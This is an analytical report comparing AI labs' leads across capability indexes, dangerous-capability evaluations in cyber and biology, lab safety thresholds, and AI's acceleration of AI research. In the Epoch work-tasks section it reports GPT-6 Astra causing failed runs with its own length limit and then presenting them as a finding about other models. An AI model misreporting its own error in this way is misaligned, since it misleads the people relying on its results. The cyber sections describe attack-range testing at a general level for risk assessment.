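Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Epoch AI, it scored 174 on the ECI, 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate of 15 points a year, 5 points is a lead of four months. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 by 17 November, so the estimated four-month lead lasted at most eight days.

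The next table shows which lab was ahead on several other measures that month.

| Measure | First place | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0 | Anthropic's Fable 5.2: 65 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 57 | 8 points |
| Text arena | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 | Meta's Muse Wonder: 1,512 | 15 points, or two to eight months |
| Arena's Coding Index | Anthropic's Fable 5.2: 1,487 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon: 1,327 | 160 points |
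| Epoch AI's work tasks | Anthropic's Fable 5.2: 82% | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | 17 percentage points |

The Artificial Analysis row compares Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's September model, so it overstates the gap between the labs if GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than the September model. METR's November results are too imprecise to separate the leading labs. OpenAI or Anthropic led on the ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the harness.

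OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, despite being weak at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields in which the most capable models could be most valuable, rather than fields that make up a large share of the economy (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). They worked with 14 specialised data companies to create 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. They judged Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Gemini 4 Neon a big improvement for Google but still overrated.

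Google's standing on the ECI shows how quickly a measured lag can grow. In October, Epoch AI gave Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, which put it 3 points, or 2.4 months, behind the joint leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. This was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. After Fable 5.2's release, the same model was 8 points, or more than six months, behind.

The ECI leads are less likely to be luck than the wide intervals in the July table suggest. In November, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable different scores are and so how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, and than Opus 5.5 at 72%. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

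These probabilities can be used to roughly estimate the error in a gap. GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in October. If the error in the difference is normally distributed, a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was ahead implies a standard error of about 3 / 2.33 = 1.3 points. With the same standard error, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would have a 90% interval of 2.9 to 7.1 points, or 2.3 to 5.7 months. This interval covers only uncertainty in the scores, not whether the ECI includes the right benchmarks.

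### Epoch AI's own work tasks

The largest difference between closely matched models came from Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed at all of them. Epoch later turned the idea into a regular evaluation.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks that resembled Epoch AI's normal work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

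The graders used a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. As Hong and colleagues point out, 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easiest requirements. A manager would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

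In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own mistake in setting the limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The leading models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with that.

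The evaluation can also become too easy. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Hong published another round of results on 17 November, covering Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Graders again scored the work by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

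Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. This 17-point gap is surprising because the two models nearly tie on the ECI, but large gaps can arise by chance when there are few tasks. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 25 / √11 = 7.5 points, and 17 points would be barely significant at the 95% level. With a standard deviation of 35 points, it would not be significant.

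If the gap is real, it may be because Epoch's work requires judgment that automatically graded benchmarks cannot test. A general advantage for Claude models is a less convincing explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had tied in October. OpenAI also came first on GDPx, which consists of professional tasks too, so Anthropic's lead may apply to work like Epoch's but not to professional work in general.

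Converting the 17 points into time requires comparing the two rounds. Anthropic's score rose from 65% to 82% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out about ten weeks apart. If the two rounds were equally hard, OpenAI was behind by about ten weeks of Anthropic's recent progress. That estimate relies on a single jump between two models, so it is much weaker than one based on a long trend.

### How correlated measures can have different winners

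Most AI benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. It compared 15 benchmarks, requiring at least five shared models for every pair, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

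A high correlation does not mean that two tests agree about which lab leads. Suppose three labs each release one model a year for four years. Every model beats all models from earlier years on both tests, but the order of each year's three models on one test is the reverse of their order on the other. Within each year, two models differ by two places and one has the same place on both tests. The squared differences add up to 8 a year, or 32 in total. For 12 models, the rank correlation is

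1 − 6 × 32 / (12 × (12² − 1)) = 0.89.

The two tests have an overall correlation of 0.89, well above Epoch's median, but no model scores highest on both in its year. Among the three models of any single year, the correlation is −1.

Epoch AI's data have this problem to some extent. The METR results it used range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from others. Epoch names METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as tests on which current models differ, despite high correlations over the whole period.

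The ECI's correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some correlation is expected because the ECI is calculated from the same benchmarks, and including models from different years raises the correlations further.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are a useful test because they came out at almost the same time, around the start of September 2026. The scores in the first two rows come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

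| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 166 | 164 | OpenAI by 1.6 months |
| ECI for software engineering | 164 | 167 | Anthropic by 2.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 | Tie |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0 | 57 | 49 | OpenAI by 8 points |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, October | 65% | 65% | Tie |

Epoch AI uses the same method for the general and software engineering versions of the ECI and scales them to the same level. Limiting the benchmarks to software engineering still changes the lead by 5 points, which equals four months if software engineering scores also rise by 15 points a year. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra's strength was mathematics, where it set a record of 170. Improvado, a marketing software company, reported that Fable 5.1 ranked first on Arena's leaderboard for agents, though its lead was within the margin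 of error.

### Predicting time horizons from benchmark scores

METR's tests take time, so people have tried to estimate new models' horizons from other scores. The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leave 15% of the variation in METR's horizons unexplained, which can be large compared with the difference between two similar models. If horizons vary across models with a standard deviation of two doublings, the typical prediction error is 2 × √0.15 = 0.77 doublings, or more than three months at METR's 131-day doubling time.

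In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro, to the ECI's data and recalculated the models' capabilities using ten difficult reasoning and agentic tests. The forecaster then fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using eight models from 2025 that METR had already tested and giving the stronger ones more weight.

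The line predicted most of the eight models' horizons well. Anthropic's models tended to have slightly shorter horizons than predicted, and several of OpenAI's had longer ones. The horizon of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 18.5% shorter than predicted, which is equivalent to 39 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

For Opus 4.6, the method predicted a far longer horizon than the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, largely because of the model's very high ARC-AGI-2 score. The forecaster adjusted the predictions to account for the earlier errors and because they suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had published their most flattering results. The adjusted guesses of about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex would have put Anthropic ahead by ten days.

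Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks. Refitting with these results lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex was then slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro led both with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex had a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2, whose estimate at that time was about 6.6 hours. Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.3 Codex was therefore at least 150 days, not the ten days the forecaster's guesses implied. The forecaster's guess was too low by a factor of 1.7 for Opus 4.6 and too high by a factor of at least 1.25 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Errors of that size are common for time horizons, but because these went in opposite directions, together they made the estimated lead more than four and a half months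 too short.

The earlier errors by lab suggested lowering the estimate for Anthropic and raising the one for OpenAI, but Anthropic's new results were higher than estimated and OpenAI's were lower. The fit included only eight models, too few per lab to show whether a lab's errors were a lasting pattern.

### When a different index gives the same answer

Some conclusions hold on every index. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied how far academic papers on AI lag behind the technology. They searched 112,303 publications and identified 18,574 that tested language models on work such as medicine, law or coding. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the ECI score of the best model tested with that of the best model available at the time of testing.

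The median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points below the frontier, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor put the frontier's progress at 12.5 points a year, so the gap equals about ten months. They repeated the analysis with arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index. On all three scales, the typical paper's model was behind the frontier and the gap was growing, but the size of the gap varied by scale.

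The gap was so large and so common that changing the index did not reverse the result. The paper's model was behind the frontier in 10,341 cases, level with it in 2,174 and ahead in 153. But two rival labs' newest models are often only 2 or 3 points apart, so changing the index can easily change which one leads.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the assumed test dates. Most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed they ran them 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduced the median gap to 3.83 points, or less than four months, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84 points, or 14 months. In the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

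Gringras and Salahshoor also examined papers that had tested a weaker model when the same company offered a better one. They counted a pair only if the two models' release dates were within 90 days of each other. The median gap was 12.63 ECI points, or 112 points on the arena's Elo scale. Almost two-thirds of the pairs consisted of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates were exactly 90 days apart. When they moved GPT-4's date by one day to match OpenAI's announcement, those pairs no longer qualified and the median fell to 8.54 ECI points.

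## Tests of specific dangerous abilities

Threat-specific evaluations test one dangerous ability at a time, such as attacking computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A four-month lead on a general index does not show whether either lab's model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### What makes a test relevant to risk

A test is relevant to catastrophic risk only if a higher score means that someone could do more harm, and some cybersecurity tests don't meet this condition. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a cyber version of the ECI. But one of them, CTI-REALM, tests only defence, by having models write rules for detecting attacks. A model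 that improved only at writing such rules would score higher on the cyber index without becoming more dangerous.

Real-world evidence can also mislead. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that increase may reflect spending rather than the model's ability, because Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is unclear.

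The testers also have to switch off the safeguards and let the model make a full effort. If a model refuses to attack a network, the test measures its safeguards, which a thief who stole the model could remove. Limits on computation also hide ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each of its short cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

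Finally, the test needs a level of performance at which the danger increases. A model that completes 24 steps of a simulated attack instead of 22 may be no more useful to a criminal, but one that can complete the whole attack without help lets people with little skill attempt something that used to require experts.

### Leads and thresholds

Suppose a harm becomes possible when a model reaches level T of some ability. What matters then is the date on which any lab first reaches T, and how long everyone else has to prepare:

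preparation time = date when attackers can use a model at level T − date when any lab first reaches T.

A lead on a general index may predict neither. In this invented example, lab B trails lab A by three months overall but leads by four months at breaking into networks:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches level G on a general index | 1 September | 1 December |
| Reaches level T at breaking into networks | 1 September | 1 May |

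Lab B reaches T in May. An analyst who assumed that models reach T when they reach G would expect lab A to reach T first, in September, and lab B to follow in December, seven months later than it does. If an open-weight model reaches T on 1 November, defenders who start preparing when lab B reaches T have six months, while those who watch only the overall leader start in September and have two.

The size of a lead can also be irrelevant. If two labs are a year apart but both far below the threshold T, neither can cause the harm. Once one lab passes T, a long lead may help defenders if the leading lab restricts access to its model and gives it to them first.

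AISI applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which attackers can run without monitoring. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to 10 months. If a lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 2 September, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps at the frontier.

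GLM-5.2 also shows that a model's overall lag can differ from its lag in one dangerous ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on a wider set of benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, it was about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind on cyber. Defenders who relied on the overall figure would have overestimated their preparation time by almost two months.

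Safeguards can change the order in which models become dangerous to the public, because a less capable model that complies can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model gets a goal and has to plan the attack, move from one computer to another and recover from its mistakes. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

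In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step cyber range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far.

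| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

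On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5, but the sample is small. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, a difference of at least three successes would occur about a quarter of the time.

The Zero Energy range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On earlier ranges, AISI had planted a route for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built Zero Energy to find out whether models could discover a route that nobody had planted. Both Astra models found one. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not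 seen models do on its ranges before.

The test conditions limit what these results show. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions open to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most company networks. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence about moving through a protected network than about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

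The Zero Energy range was saturated the first time AISI used it, because every completed run succeeded. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12, so success rates on the range can't show which Astra model is more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, though. Its median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

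The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra illustrate a threshold. OpenAI released the models 55 days apart, and Astra scored 6 points higher on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. On Zero Energy, Sol never completed the attack, while Astra completed it in every finished run. Sol's failure doesn't prove that it lacked the ability, since AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

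Tests of separate skills had shown a much smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the same two models:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

A long attack can fail at any step, so small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing it. If an attack had 30 independent steps, a model that succeeded at each one 94% of the time would complete about 16% of its attempts, while one that succeeded 99% of the time would complete 74%. The last row is more reassuring, because avoiding detection matters a great deal on a network with active defenders, which Zero Energy did not have.

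AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other labs'. Without comparable results for Anthropic or Google, the table above doesn't establish that OpenAI leads at attacking hardened networks, let alone by how many months.

Other tests cover more labs but use older models. On CyScenarioBench, which requires models to carry out complete attacks, Anthropic reported 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so its score is weak evidence of Google's position a year later.

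CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under the same conditions, with some of their safeguards off. On ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an exploit a model can build from a known weakness, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. Only the ExploitBench gap is far larger than the sampling error, so Anthropic was clearly ahead at building exploits but not at every cyber skill.

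### Biology

Test scores are harder to link to harm in biology, because part of the work takes place in a laboratory. A model can answer a question correctly without enabling a beginner to do the experiment.

Knowledge is the easiest part of a dangerous ability to test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. If the two models' errors were independent, the gap between them would have to be almost 8 points to be statistically significant. It was 6.2 points, so the test didn't establish that OpenAI was ahead of Google. In a report that predates Mythos Preview, AISI also found that models outperformed PhD-level experts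 at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems.

Some tests measure planning, which is a step closer to harm. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.5 times as much. The groups were small, and a written plan may omit the practical skills that beginners lack.

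A randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested those skills directly. Its 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled work with viruses, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

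Beginners found the whole series so hard that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The interval is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The trial does show that help from models with high scores on virology questions didn't make most novices competent laboratory workers. But it used models from mid-2025, and frontier models have improved a lot since then.

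None of this evidence shows how many months any of today's top labs leads another in biology. The laboratory trial measured the benefit of having AI at all, and Anthropic's trial covered only its own models. Two reports on GLM-5.2 compare models from different labs, but they mainly compare safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI, a nonprofit, placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

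### Where the labs draw their lines

Labs publish policies in which they name dangerous levels of ability and commit to stronger protections when a model reaches them. The table summarises the thresholds for misuse in the three policies as they stood in 2025. Labs revise these policies, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview already uses new labels for its biological threat models.

| Lab | Biology | Cyber |
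|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: helps experts create dangerous new threats, or does the whole job alone | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: attacks hardened targets without human help |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make and use such weapons. A higher level covers help to state programmes | No formal threshold |
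| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

The same model can cross the threshold under one of these definitions but not under another. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with what people could do in 2021. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20% can with the tools available today, and 30% can with a new model. The model triples their success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by half compared with today. If a lab set its threshold at a doubling, the model would cross it on the first comparison but not on the second.

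Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, so applying them requires a judgment about attackers as well as a test of the model. If few people want to attempt a given attack, or if defences improve, a more capable model could remain below the threshold. Google DeepMind also sets an alert level below each threshold, so a model can trigger the alert without reaching the threshold.

A lab that waits for proof that its model has crossed a danger threshold will announce the crossing later than a lab that acts when it can't rule one out, even if their models are equally capable. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model needed them, because it could not rule that out. OpenAI took a similar view of Astra before its release, when preliminary tests left it unable to rule out the Critical level for cyber. It had rated GPT-5.6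 Sol lower, at High.

OpenAI's wording also leaves room for disagreement. A model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a "hardened" target when given a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems by itself. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy follows many good security practices but had no active defenders. Whether Astra meets the Critical definition therefore depends partly on whether such a network counts as hardened.

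The order in which labs announce that they have crossed a threshold is a poor measure of which lab is ahead. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, so no Claude model could have crossed one under that policy, however good it was at writing exploits.

### Can a general index stand in for these tests?

Threat-specific tests are expensive, and labs and governments keep some of the results private. A general index would make catastrophic risk much easier to track, and there is a reasonable case for trying one. Breaking into a network requires programming, planning and persistence, which all raise scores on ordinary benchmarks. The general factor shared by those scores should therefore cover much of what an attacker needs.

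The pace of progress fits this argument. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the same period from METR's results, which are mostly on software tasks. Models also rank similarly on cyber and programming tests. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 rank in the same order on CAISI's ExploitBench and PortBench, a test of translating programs into other languages. With DeepSeek V4 Pro included, the rank correlation between CTF-Archive and PortBench is 0.8. However, five models is a very small sample, and PortBench measures only programming.

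Different labs can also lead two trends that rise at the same speed. AISI's 4.7-month estimate predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than that trend predicted.

The opposing position is that labs can raise one dangerous ability without raising everything else. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at its release (90% interval three to 13 months). GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was three months ahead (one to five months). After adjusting for release dates, Anthropic led OpenAI on cyber by about three and a half months. On the general ECI, the closest comparison is between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, where Anthropic leads by 1.9 months. An early version of Mythos Preview had been about level with GPT-5.5 on cyber, so further work on a single model created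 most of the cyber lead.

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the American frontier on many benchmarks, but it scored only 32% on ExploitBench in tests by CAISI. That was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the 57.2% that Mythos Preview had reached. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. If American models refuse to write exploits for the public, a model trained on their answers would learn very little about writing them. For DeepSeek's V4, the gap was smaller on short cyber tasks than overall. CAISI put the model about eight months behind overall, while AISI found it only five months behind on its narrow cyber tasks and more than seven months behind on a longer simulated attack.

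Index scores can also be a poor guide to dangerous abilities because of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A score from a standard harness may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model, better tools and a larger budget. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI also found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits.

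This matters more when the labs are close. For GLM-5.2, the overall and cyber lags differ by almost two months. For Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026, the two leads differ by a little over one and a half months, and for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the general and software engineering leads differ by four months. Suppose that such differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of three months. A lab that leads by one month overall would then trail on a given dangerous ability 37% of the time, and a lab that leads by three months would trail 16% of the time. A reversal as large as the one in the invented example, from three months behind to four months ahead, would occur about 1% of the time.

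A general index can give a rough idea of when some lab will reach a dangerous level of an ability, and so when to start testing for it. But it can't reliably identify which of two close rivals will get there first. With several labs and many dangerous abilities, labs are likely to rank differently on a few of those abilities than they do on the index, and the first to reach a dangerous level may well be a lab that isn't in the lead overall.

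## Measures of AI's contribution to AI research

Skill at AI research differs from other dangerous abilities because it could bring all of them sooner. If a lab's models speed up its research, its next models will arrive earlier and may be better at breaking into networks, at biology and at research itself. A lab that is slightly ahead today could then extend its lead and be the first to reach dangerous levels of every other ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track skill at AI research in their safety policies.

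### Would faster research extend a lead?

If lab A's best model gains gA points a year on an index and lab B's gains gB, the gap after t months is

gap = current gap + (gA − gB) × t / 12.

Predicting a lab's lead requires knowing how much AI speeds up its rivals' research as well as its own. Suppose lab A leads lab B by 5 ECI points, and AI has doubled A's pace from 15 to 30 points a year. A year later, A leads by 20 points if B still gains 15 points a year, but by only 5 if AI has doubled B's pace too.

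Copying also limits the gap. Suppose B learns each of A's new methods three months after A starts using it, and discovers nothing itself. B's scores then follow A's with a three-month delay. If A gains 15 points a year, the gap is 3.75 points. If faster research doubles that rate to 30, the gap grows to 7.5 points, but A's lead is still three months.

An advance can spread slowly between labs, as reasoning models did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum writer commenting on METR's findings about Anthropic points out that OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced these models. Anthropic's pace did not roughly double until late 2025, when Anthropic caught up. OpenAI's faster progress kept it ahead for much of the time in between.

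Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a shortage of computing power could stop faster research from producing much faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more work researchers would have to do to double a lab's overall progress.

A model's capability depends on how much computation its training uses and how efficient the training methods are. If progress doubles while training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the total, they now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

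Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

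The result depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If labour had half the weight Cotra gives it, the same improvement in methods would take 16 to 81 times the labour.

This also explains why research activity can increase much more than progress does. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before they used AI tools heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By Cotra's calculation, even a true eightfold gain in labour would not quite double the lab's overall progress.

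### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

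METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken almost two years.

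Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

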